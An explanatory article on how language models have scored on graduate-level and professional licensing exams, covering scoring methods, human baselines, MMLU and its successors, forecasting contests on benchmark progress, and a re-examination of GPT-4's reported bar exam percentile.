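# AI performance on graduate-level and professional licensing examinations: how fast it rose and what it can forecast

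## What the examinations are and what a score means

Since about 2020, AI companies and academic researchers have tested language models on the exams people take to enter graduate school, finish a university course or practise a profession such as law or medicine. Over the next six years, the models went from failing most of these exams to scoring at or above expert level on many of them. People use the scores to compare models and to judge how close AI has come to the people who take the same exams. The second purpose requires more care, because a score depends on how the tester posed the questions. It also reveals little about how a model compares with people unless the scores of a known group are available for comparison.

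A language model is a program that takes in and produces text. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further on human judgements of its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both steps for GPT-4, then the company's newest model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. A reasoning model, a type common since late 2024, is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

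### How a model takes an exam

The tester sends the model a written question with instructions on how to format the answer, and the model replies in text. For multiple-choice questions, a short program finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the official answer key. Either a person with a marking guide or a second language model judges essays. Comparison with a key is by far the most common method. Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a model as judge and 13.0% used human raters (some used more than one method).

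Turning an exam paper into a published score can take many steps. For GPT-4, OpenAI used recent official past papers where it could get them and bought commercial practice papers where it could not. For most multiple-choice sections, staff adjusted their method on one paper, then ran the model once on another for the final score. The model wrote an explanation before choosing each answer. One or two paid contractors with relevant grading experience marked the formal essays. Staff then combined the section marks using each exam's public scoring formula and estimated the share of human candidates who would score lower.

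### The kinds of paper

Admission tests rank applicants for a limited number of places. Familiar examples are the LSAT, for US law schools, and the GRE, for graduate schools in general, neither of which has a pass mark. Some admission tests come later in a career. Spain uses national multiple-choice exams to allot specialist training places in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) reports 34,553 candidates for 12,366 places in the 2026 round.

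A professor sets a course final for one class, often as essays, and grades the answers against one another, so the only human scores available for comparison are those of a few dozen students. A public or professional authority sets licensing exams, which people must pass before practising. These exams test for minimum competence, so a pass does not show that someone excels.

Graduate-level research benchmarks have the format of exams, but no official body sets them and they have no pass mark. Researchers write or collect the questions themselves, usually because older tests have become too easy for models. These benchmarks have no regular candidates, so human scores exist only if the researchers recruited people to take the test.

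### Why exams became a yardstick

AI researchers were using exam questions long before language models could answer many of them. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, a 2019 overview of one such project, traces the practice to a 1997 program for the synonym questions in TOEFL, a test of English. In Japan, the Todai project built systems to take the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, sometimes using questions that people had first reworded or annotated. The project ended in 2016, partly because its builders could not get a machine to understand meaning broadly enough.

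Exams are attractive as tests of AI mostly for practical reasons. Multiple-choice exams cost almost nothing to mark, and exam boards have already written the questions and collected scores from thousands or millions of people. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, added that exams are easy for outsiders to understand and range from simple questions to hard ones, so weak systems can answer some questions while strong systems still find others difficult.

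Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, judged most such advantages minor or illusory. He argued that human scores were of little use for comparison because a program's abilities don't match those of a person of any age. He granted that the public readily accepts exam results, but thought people read too much into them. After one research team reported that its system had the verbal IQ of a four-year-old, newspapers announced that a machine was as smart as a four-year-old. His main complaint was that exams test what people find hard and omit what everyone knows, such as the fact that you can't fit a watermelon into a sandwich bag by folding it.

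Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test such knowledge indirectly. For example, a school science question about two plants, one near a sunny window and one in a dark room, is hard to answer without knowing that windows let in light. Their point is fair, but an exam cannot show how many gaps of the kind Davis described remain, because examiners have no reason to include a question that every candidate gets right.

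### Conditions that change a score

An exam's format strongly affects its scores. On a four-option exam, a candidate who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 70%. The options can also hint at the right answer. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on the Spanish exams would score 34.6%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Spain gives three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. The researchers report the models' results as the percentage of right answers, without this deduction, so they are not Spanish exam marks. Free-response questions prevent candidates from guessing among options, but they need a judge, who may be slow, expensive or inconsistent.

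The prompt, the text given to the model, may include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). OpenAI gave GPT-4 worked explanations from a similar exam. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many models on the same benchmarks, uses no examples on its main question-and-answer tests and asks the model to reason step by step. It has recorded models scoring 13% to 15% on a four-option test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not put their answers in the required form. In another case, Epoch's score was ten points below the developer's. It suspected that different settings were responsible but could not identify them, since testers often do not publish their prompts.

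Exact prompt wording seems to matter less for recent reasoning models, at least on simple multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes a trial in which different prompts and sampling settings moved one model's average by at most six percentage points on a 198-question test, which is within the range of chance. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or about three points for a score of 75% on 198 questions, so differences of a few points on a short exam deserve little weight.

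Reasoning models also have a setting for how much reasoning they may produce before they answer. Many can run at low, medium or high effort, and a score is hard to interpret if the effort level isn't reported. The setting can also fail unnoticed. Epoch AI found that one hosting company's service did not receive it correctly, so all three levels performed the same.

Giving a model tools turns a closed-book exam into an open-book one. A calculator or code execution helps with arithmetic. Web search helps with facts, but it may also lead the model to a site that reproduces the question with its answer, so testers have to keep adding to a list of blocked sites. Scores also depend on whether the model receives the exam's images. García-Hidalgo and colleagues supplied them by hand for the medical exam but withheld them for the nursing and pharmacy exams, so some of those questions were a different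 task for the model than for the candidates.

The number of attempts can make the largest difference to a score. Suppose a model makes three tries at each question and has an independent 70% chance of being right on each try. Its average score is 70%. If a question counts as right when at least two of the three tries are right, the score is 78%. If one right try is enough, it is 97%. A user who asks once should expect 70%. Reaching 97% in practice would take three tries and somebody who can pick out the right answer.

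### Pass marks, percentiles and human baselines

A pass mark is the lowest score an authority will accept. Each authority decides how much a newcomer must know, so the same score can pass in one place and fail in another. On the Uniform Bar Examination, a US licensing exam for lawyers scored on a 400-point scale, the 2025 pass mark was 260 in Minnesota, 266 in New York and 270 in Arizona, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*.

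A percentile is the share of a stated group of test-takers who scored lower. It can be coarse. For example, about 15% of candidates get the top grade of 5 in AP Biology, an exam for US high-school students, so a 5 places a model only somewhere between the 85th and the 100th percentile. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

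How good a score looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people take a 200-question exam with a pass mark of 120. Their average score is 140, 300 of them fail, and 500 score below 140. Twenty practising specialists take the same exam and average 176. A model that answers 140 questions correctly is 20 marks above the pass mark, level with the candidates' average, and 36 marks below the specialists' average. Its percentile also depends on the comparison group. It is at the 50th percentile among all 1,000 candidates but at the 29th among the 700 who passed, because only 200 of those scored below 140.

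Real gaps can be about as wide. In the Spanish medical exam of January 2026, the average candidate got 65.3% of the questions right, while medical faculty agreed with the official key on 97%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since agreeing with a key is not the same as taking an exam. A claim of "human level" could refer to any score between them, a range of more than 30 percentage points.

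AI researchers often choose the people they compare models with carelessly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes their tendency to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and paid online workers. The paper proposes rating each question by the share *p* of the world's population that could answer it, on the scale −log(*p*). In base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A weakness of the method is that nobody has tested the world's population, so the paper uses a language model to estimate *p* from the results of smaller groups. The scale is still a useful reminder that the "average" candidate in a professional exam is already highly selected.

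### Faults in the tests themselves

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the data a model was trained on. It can make an exam measure memory rather than ability. For GPT-4, OpenAI rescored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. Newly written exams reduce the problem, though similar questions may have circulated for years.

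An answer-key error is an official answer that is wrong or open to dispute. Davis gives an example from a physics practice test, in which two charged masses hang motionless in space because their electric repulsion balances gravity. The official answer is that both charges must be positive, but both could instead be negative. Such errors lower the highest score that a correct test-taker can reach, and they matter most when models already score close to that limit.

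A test is saturated when the best models score near its maximum and its scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal measure of saturation and separates it from reaching human level. Models can score above the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving an exam to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Exam boards choose and calibrate their questions on human candidates. Because of how students learn, a right answer about one drug is evidence that a student knows the rest of the chapter. Somebody has to check whether the same inference holds for a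 model.

The Spanish exams offer a partial check. If models were just very strong candidates, they should mostly miss the questions people found hardest. García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated that case, allowing for scores near the ceiling, and expected a rank correlation of 0.63 between how hard questions were for people and for models. They observed 0.40. On 147 of 828 questions, all twelve model set-ups answered correctly but fewer than half of the human answers were right. That was about three times as many such questions as the simulation predicted. Each set-up took the exams only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models' pattern of strengths looks different from a human candidate's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI human tests, which seems too strong, because a score still shows how many of these questions a model can answer and allows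 comparison between models. But a score alone cannot support the conclusions an employer or licensing board would draw from the same score in a person.

### Three meanings of "human-equivalent"

Human-equivalent performance means doing as well as a stated group of people on a stated range of tasks. In discussions of exams, the phrase has three meanings, and writers often switch between them.

The weakest meaning is that the model scores as well as the average person who takes the exam. Candidates for a licence are mostly recent graduates, so this compares the model with beginners. A stricter meaning is that the model does as well as a qualified expert on exam questions. Evidence for this has to include results from experts who answered the same questions under known conditions. The third meaning is that the model can do the expert's job. A lawyer or doctor has to find out what the problem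 is, deal with clients or patients, and carry a case through over days or months, and exams test very little of this. Studies of the work itself are needed to show whether exam scores still predict how well a model would do it.

These meanings do not rank neatly from easiest to hardest to meet. A surgeon with twenty years' practice might well do badly on the basic-science paper that a student passed last week, but the surgeon is still the one to trust with an operation. The invented model with 140 marks out of 200 is human-equivalent in the first sense and falls 36 marks short in the second. Its score does not show whether it is human-equivalent in the third.

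## MMLU and the forecasters who tried to predict it

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test that covers law, medicine and dozens of other subjects. Some models barely beat guessing in 2020, and four years later some had almost no room left to improve. Forecasters began making dated predictions of the scores in 2021, so MMLU can be used to measure both how fast scores rose and how well people predicted the rise.

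### What the test contains

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because models kept catching up with people on earlier language benchmarks within about a year. Those benchmarks mostly tested language skills and everyday common sense, while MMLU was meant to cover subjects people have to study.

Students collected 15,908 questions for MMLU from free online sources, including practice questions for the GRE and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The questions each have four options and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions per subject. One medical question asks which damaged blood vessel explains why a man's blood calcium fell after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels.

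In the original procedure, testers give the model up to five solved examples from the same subject and then a new question. Its answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability, so it cannot work through the problem first.

Paid online workers with no special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. The "expert" score that later announcements often cited, 89.8%, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on each real exam where one was available (about 87% for the medical exam) and made an educated guess where it wasn't. The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical person who scores near the top in all 57 subjects.

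The best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions scored about 25%, the same as guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question sets, scored 48.9%. GPT-3's knowledge was uneven. It got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and did better on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence.

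Professional law was among the weak subjects, and Hendrycks and colleagues tried to improve it with specialised training. They gave a small model about 2,000 extra law questions, and it reached 32.8%. Training on 1.6 million summaries of court cases raised that only to 36.1%. In 2020, they thought it unclear whether larger models alone would solve the test, partly because little text exists on obscure subjects.

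### The climb to the low 90s

DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5% in mid-2022. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and that December Google announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the expert estimate. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 92.3% in September 2024.

These scores came from different procedures. For the 90.0% result, Google had Gemini Ultra write out its reasoning, sampled 32 answers to each question and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five examples and no written reasoning. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with that method, so whether it beat GPT-4 depended on the method used.

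The best MMLU score rose by about 17 points a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then by only six points in the following 18 months. Over those 18 months, however, the share of wrong answers fell by nearly half, from 13.6% to 7.7%. Near the top of a test, gains in points are a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

MMLU gradually lost its value for comparing frontier models, roughly between late 2023 and early 2025. By then the leading models scored above 90%, and differences in prompting could affect scores more than differences between models. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that the newest models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had mostly cracked the test. The article was about Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test whose creation Hendrycks also led.

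### Errors in the answer key and a harder successor

Faulty questions are a bigger problem for MMLU than chance variation. With 14,079 questions in the test set, the standard error of a 90% score is only about a quarter of a percentage point. For MMLU-Redux, published in 2024, researchers rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions in the whole test had errors, such as a wrong official answer, several right answers or no right answer. The error rate varied widely by subject, reaching 57% among the virology questions they checked.

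This gives a rough ceiling of about 95%, the score of a candidate who answers every sound question correctly and gets a quarter of the faulty ones by luck. The true limit could be somewhat higher, since a badly worded question may still have an obvious intended answer. Scores in the low 90s are therefore within a few points of the highest score possible through knowledge alone. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce mistakes in the official answers, most likely from memory.

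Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the questions. If it had, their wording should have been easy for it to predict, and its accuracy should have been highest in the subjects with the most predictable wording. Accuracy instead tended to be lower in those subjects (the correlation was −0.43 without worked examples and −0.56 with them). This was a reasonable check at the time, but it compares only subject averages. It also cannot rule out memorisation in later models, whose developers gathered training data after the questions had been online for years.

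MMLU-Pro, also from 2024, was meant to make the test useful again. Its makers removed easy and faulty questions, added harder ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of options from four to ten. It has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 88.7% on MMLU, got 72.6% on MMLU-Pro.

Some of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. With *n* options, a model that can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, so GPT-4o's scores imply a *k* of about 85% on MMLU and 70% on MMLU-Pro. That gap is nearly as large as the gap between the raw scores, so the newer test was harder for the model.

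MMLU-Pro did not stay hard for long. In January 2025, eight months after GPT-4o's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 scored 84.0% on it. R1 scored 90.8% on MMLU and 92.9% on MMLU-Redux, so cleaning up the questions raised its score by about two points.

### The 2021 contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MMLU paper, leads a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 the group paid forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems that require a written answer rather than a multiple-choice one. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH.

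Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each date, so readers can check their stated uncertainty as well as their central guess. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a later set of questions on another forecasting site, reproduces the rules. Any score in a published paper or an official company announcement counted, even if the model was not public, as long as its developers had not specifically trained it on MMLU data.

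By the first deadline, AI had improved on two of the four benchmarks far more than the forecasters expected. Their median forecast for MMLU was 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Their median for MATH was 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. Both scores were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, were only a few points off, one too low and one too high. The problem had to do with language models, and perhaps not with forecasting AI in general.

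The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google announced it on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

In 2021, the forecasters' median predictions for MATH were 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, with an interval of roughly 40% to 60% for the 2025 forecast. Minerva almost reached the 2025 median three years early. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 by how high these forecasts were, and he suspected that most of his colleagues expected even lower scores.

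### Better forecasts from mid-2022

After this result, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise with his research group.

For MMLU, the group first estimated how a model combining the strengths of existing ones would score. Chinchilla held the overall record at 67.5% but scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75%. Those subjects are 19 of the 57, so a model with the strengths of both would gain (75 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. Likely technical improvements would add another five points. Alternatively, scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and a year at three-quarters of that pace would raise the 74.2% to 85%. Steinhardt settled on a median of about 83%.

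Scores on MATH had risen 2.9 points a month, a pace that would have taken them to 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so the group also made a projection at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

GPT-4 then scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a version of it that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics scored 69.6% on MATH. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt placed the MATH score at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Two results cannot establish that a forecaster is well calibrated, but his reasoning also held up fairly well. He had expected general improvements in language models to drive MMLU scores, and they did.

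The Hypermind forecasters were wrong about MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, below the 74.2% already effectively achievable by combining Chinchilla and Minerva. Steinhardt said at the time that the forecast seemed too low. The forecasters' median for MATH, 64.1%, was reasonably accurate.

Metaculus users forecast scores for all three remaining dates. Anyone can submit predictions on the site. The table compares their median forecasts from July 2022 with the best scores companies had announced by each date.

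| Deadline | MATH: contest median, 2021 | MATH: Metaculus median, July 2022 | MATH: best score | MMLU: Metaculus median, July 2022 | MMLU: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% | 83% | 86.4% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | 80.6% on one try, 91.1% choosing among 256 | 88% | about 90% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 97.3%, on a 500-question subset | 93% | at least 92.3% |

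The 2024 MATH scores are from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with special training in mathematics, and the 2025 MATH score is from DeepSeek's R1. The best qualifying result for either year could be slightly higher.

The MMLU forecasts in the table were very accurate. When the highest score the crowd had seen was 67.5%, it predicted 93% for a date three years away and was right to within about a point. The ceiling helped, because a forecast in the 90s has little room for error. MATH was harder to predict, and the crowd erred in both directions. Its last forecast for June 2023, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, had a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, so it had slightly overcorrected. Its forecast for 2025 was about nine points too low.

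### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI or other fields the tournament covered, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many topics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

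Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. For scores like these, that probability makes most sense as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
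|---|---|---|
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts are somewhat defensible. Events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four, and better language models drove all four of these outcomes, so they amount to fewer than four independent misses. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend, especially on MMLU. Their first forecasts for MATH were even worse. Steinhardt pointed out that, at about the time Minerva reached 50.3%, they put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

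Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Across the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group.

Forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in an earlier tournament. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction, so the underestimation seems to have been particular to benchmark scores.

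### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters in 2021 had very little evidence. MMLU was less than a year old, MATH was newer, and researchers had tested only a few models on either. A score of 6.9% on MATH could have meant that models were years away from solving such problems, or that nobody had yet made a serious attempt. The forecasters should therefore have given very wide distributions, but the ones they gave were narrow.

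This was partly Hypermind's fault, since its website limited how much uncertainty people could enter. The pay was also poor: each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, or about $80 per person with 60 to 70 participants. But better conditions did not solve the problem. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width of the distribution. The group gave about a 75% chance that the score would be lower than the 50.3% Minerva actually reached in 2022.

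New methods account for much of the surprise on MATH. Researchers found that models solved many more problems if they wrote out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer also helped. Minerva combined both methods with extra training on mathematical text. A trend line fitted to earlier models could not have included this kind of jump. The later rise to 69.6% had more ordinary causes. Steinhardt guessed that about 11 of the extra points came from a larger and better-trained model, and eight from training it on its own step-by-step solutions.

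On MMLU, scale mattered more than technique. DeepMind showed with Chinchilla in 2022 that developers had been training their models on too little text for their size, so they could make large gains by correcting the balance. Companies were also willing to spend far more than forecasters assumed, and forecasters who expect small budgets will also expect slow progress from scale. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, noted in 2023 that both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Its own guess was over $1 billion by 2025.

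A participant in both contests commented under Steinhardt's 2023 post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So for part of that time, other forecasters were trying to predict a score OpenAI already had.

Simply extending the trend was not always the best way to forecast scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a simple program that continued existing trends beat individual participants across its questions. But in July 2022, extending the recent pace unchanged would have given about 89% for MMLU a year later, a little too high, and 85% for MATH, 15 points too high. Steinhardt did better by starting from the trend and then allowing for the slowdown seen on other benchmarks. In 2021, forecasters had barely any trend to start from. They had plenty of data by the time of a later survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How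 well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey's median forecasts on other benchmarks were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test where some respondents had relied on how hard it looked.

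## The US bar exam and the law school admission test

No group of experts had taken MMLU, so its makers had to estimate how well experts would do. Law graduates in the United States take the bar exam every February and July, so a model's score can be compared with those of real candidates. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score near the top 10% of test-takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored near the bottom 10%. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the claim. GPT-4 almost certainly did pass, but the percentile was misleading, apparently because it was based on a comparison with an unusually weak group of candidates.

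### The exam and its 400 points

Many states use the Uniform Bar Examination, which takes 12 hours over two days. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, with an average of 1 minute 48 seconds for each. Another 30% comes from six half-hour essay questions. The last 20% comes from two 90-minute performance tests, in which candidates do legal work, such as writing a memo, using a file of documents and a small set of legal sources. The law is that of an invented state and may contradict real law, so candidates have to rely on what they are given.

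The multiple-choice half and the written half are each worth 200 points. States mark the written answers, usually on a six-point scale. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) then scales those marks to the multiple-choice scores, so the two halves have about the same average and spread. The individual parts generally have no minimum score, so strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. When researchers tested GPT-4, state pass marks ran from 260 to 273 out of 400.

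### How GPT-4 passed

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions right with the best prompt and settings they tried. Candidates typically need about 58% to 62% to pass. Models had been improving so quickly that they thought one could pass this part within 18 months, and one did in about three. OpenAI's report mentions a version of GPT-4 dated December 16, 2022, so a model that could pass may already have existed when they made the forecast.

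*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind OpenAI's announcement. For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used a full-length practice exam sold by NCBE and averaged the results over several runs. GPT-4 scored 75.7%, compared with 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and 68% for the average student. It beat the student average in five of seven subjects but scored below it in torts and constitutional law. OpenAI found none of the questions in GPT-4's training data, but it searched for exact strings of 50 characters and could have missed reworded copies.

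The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. The team gave GPT-4 each sub-question separately, lightly reworded as a full sentence, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on the marks. They compared GPT-4's answers with good candidate answers published by state bars. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, where 4 is usually a pass. ChatGPT averaged 3.0 and 2.8.

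GPT-4 made some serious mistakes. It had trouble identifying who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, and it misapplied the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law. On the performance tests, it mostly kept to the materials supplied. The researchers had expected these tests to be harder for it than the essays because it would have to disregard real law.

The total was 297 points (157 + 84 + 56), one fewer than in OpenAI's report. The written points match a direct conversion of the marks: 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 for the essays and 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 for the performance tests. In the real exam, the points a mark earns also depend on how other candidates did, so the written half of the total is approximate.

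### Gains on other exams

OpenAI tested both models on dozens of other exams. GPT-4's rise on the bar exam was the largest in percentile points.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) | Gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Examination | 213 (about 10th) | 298 (about 90th) | 80 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 66–69 |
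| GRE quantitative | 147 (about 25th) | 163 (about 80th) | 55 |
| LSAT | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) | 48 |
| GRE verbal | 154 (about 63rd) | 169 (about 99th) | 36 |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 0 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 0 |

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took the size of the jump as one reason for suspicion. (The paper gives the LSAT gain as 40 points, but OpenAI's own figures make it 48, or 43 for a version of GPT-4 that could not see images.)

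Percentile gains are a poor way to compare exams. Most candidates score near the middle, so the same improvement moves a candidate past more people there than near the top. If scores follow a bell curve, the bar gain is about 2.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The GRE verbal gain is about 2.0 and the LSAT gain 1.4, although the LSAT gain is larger than the GRE verbal gain in percentile points. The biology gain is at least 2.7, so the bar exam was not such an outlier.

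GPT-4's essay results on other exams are a better reason to doubt its bar result. It scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on GRE writing or on either AP English exam, and written answers count for half of the bar exam score. This evidence is only suggestive, because markers in those exams judge the quality of the writing, while bar examiners look mainly for correct legal analysis.

### Who was in the comparison group

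OpenAI's report gives no source for its bar exam percentile, and NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a chart available online. Martínez looked at the best-known charts of this kind, which cover the Illinois bar exam in the years just before Illinois adopted the Uniform Bar Exam.

On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, which fits OpenAI's claim. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart, compared with 282 on the July 2018 chart.

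On the July chart, 290 is at the 59th percentile and 300 is at the 70th, so GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th. The July group still includes repeat candidates, who make up about 23% of it nationally and average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-timers alone, and then among first-timers who passed, as a closer match to qualified lawyers.

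| Comparison group | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, written parts | GPT-3.5, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th | 2nd |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0th |

### The percentile worked out

The average first-time candidate scores 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Since NCBE scales the written half to match, the average total should be about 2 × 143.8 = 287.6. Martínez estimated the standard deviation from New York's results with the formula σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with an area to its left equal to the share of candidates who failed. The paper does not give the result, but its percentiles imply about 35 points.

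GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the average for first-time candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That mark is 17.6 points, or 0.50 standard deviations, below the average. Out of 1,000 first-time test-takers, roughly 308 fail and 692 pass. About 617 score below GPT-4. Subtracting the 308 who fail leaves 309 who pass, so GPT-4 outscores about 45% of those who pass.

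The paper's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, but its results give the 45th. The difference may come from rounding GPT-4's score up to 300, which is at the 48th percentile in one of the paper's tables.

A standard deviation of 35 is probably a little high. It is about twice that of the multiple-choice half, which would be right only if everyone did exactly as well on the written half as on multiple choice. But the conclusion barely changes with a standard deviation of 30, which would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile of first-timers and the 49th of those who passed.

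The 15th percentile for written work is a less reliable estimate. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam, but concedes that this is implausible, since people can pass with weak essays if they do well on multiple choice. Including those who passed this way would raise GPT-4's percentile somewhat, though the model would probably still rank well below the average successful candidate.

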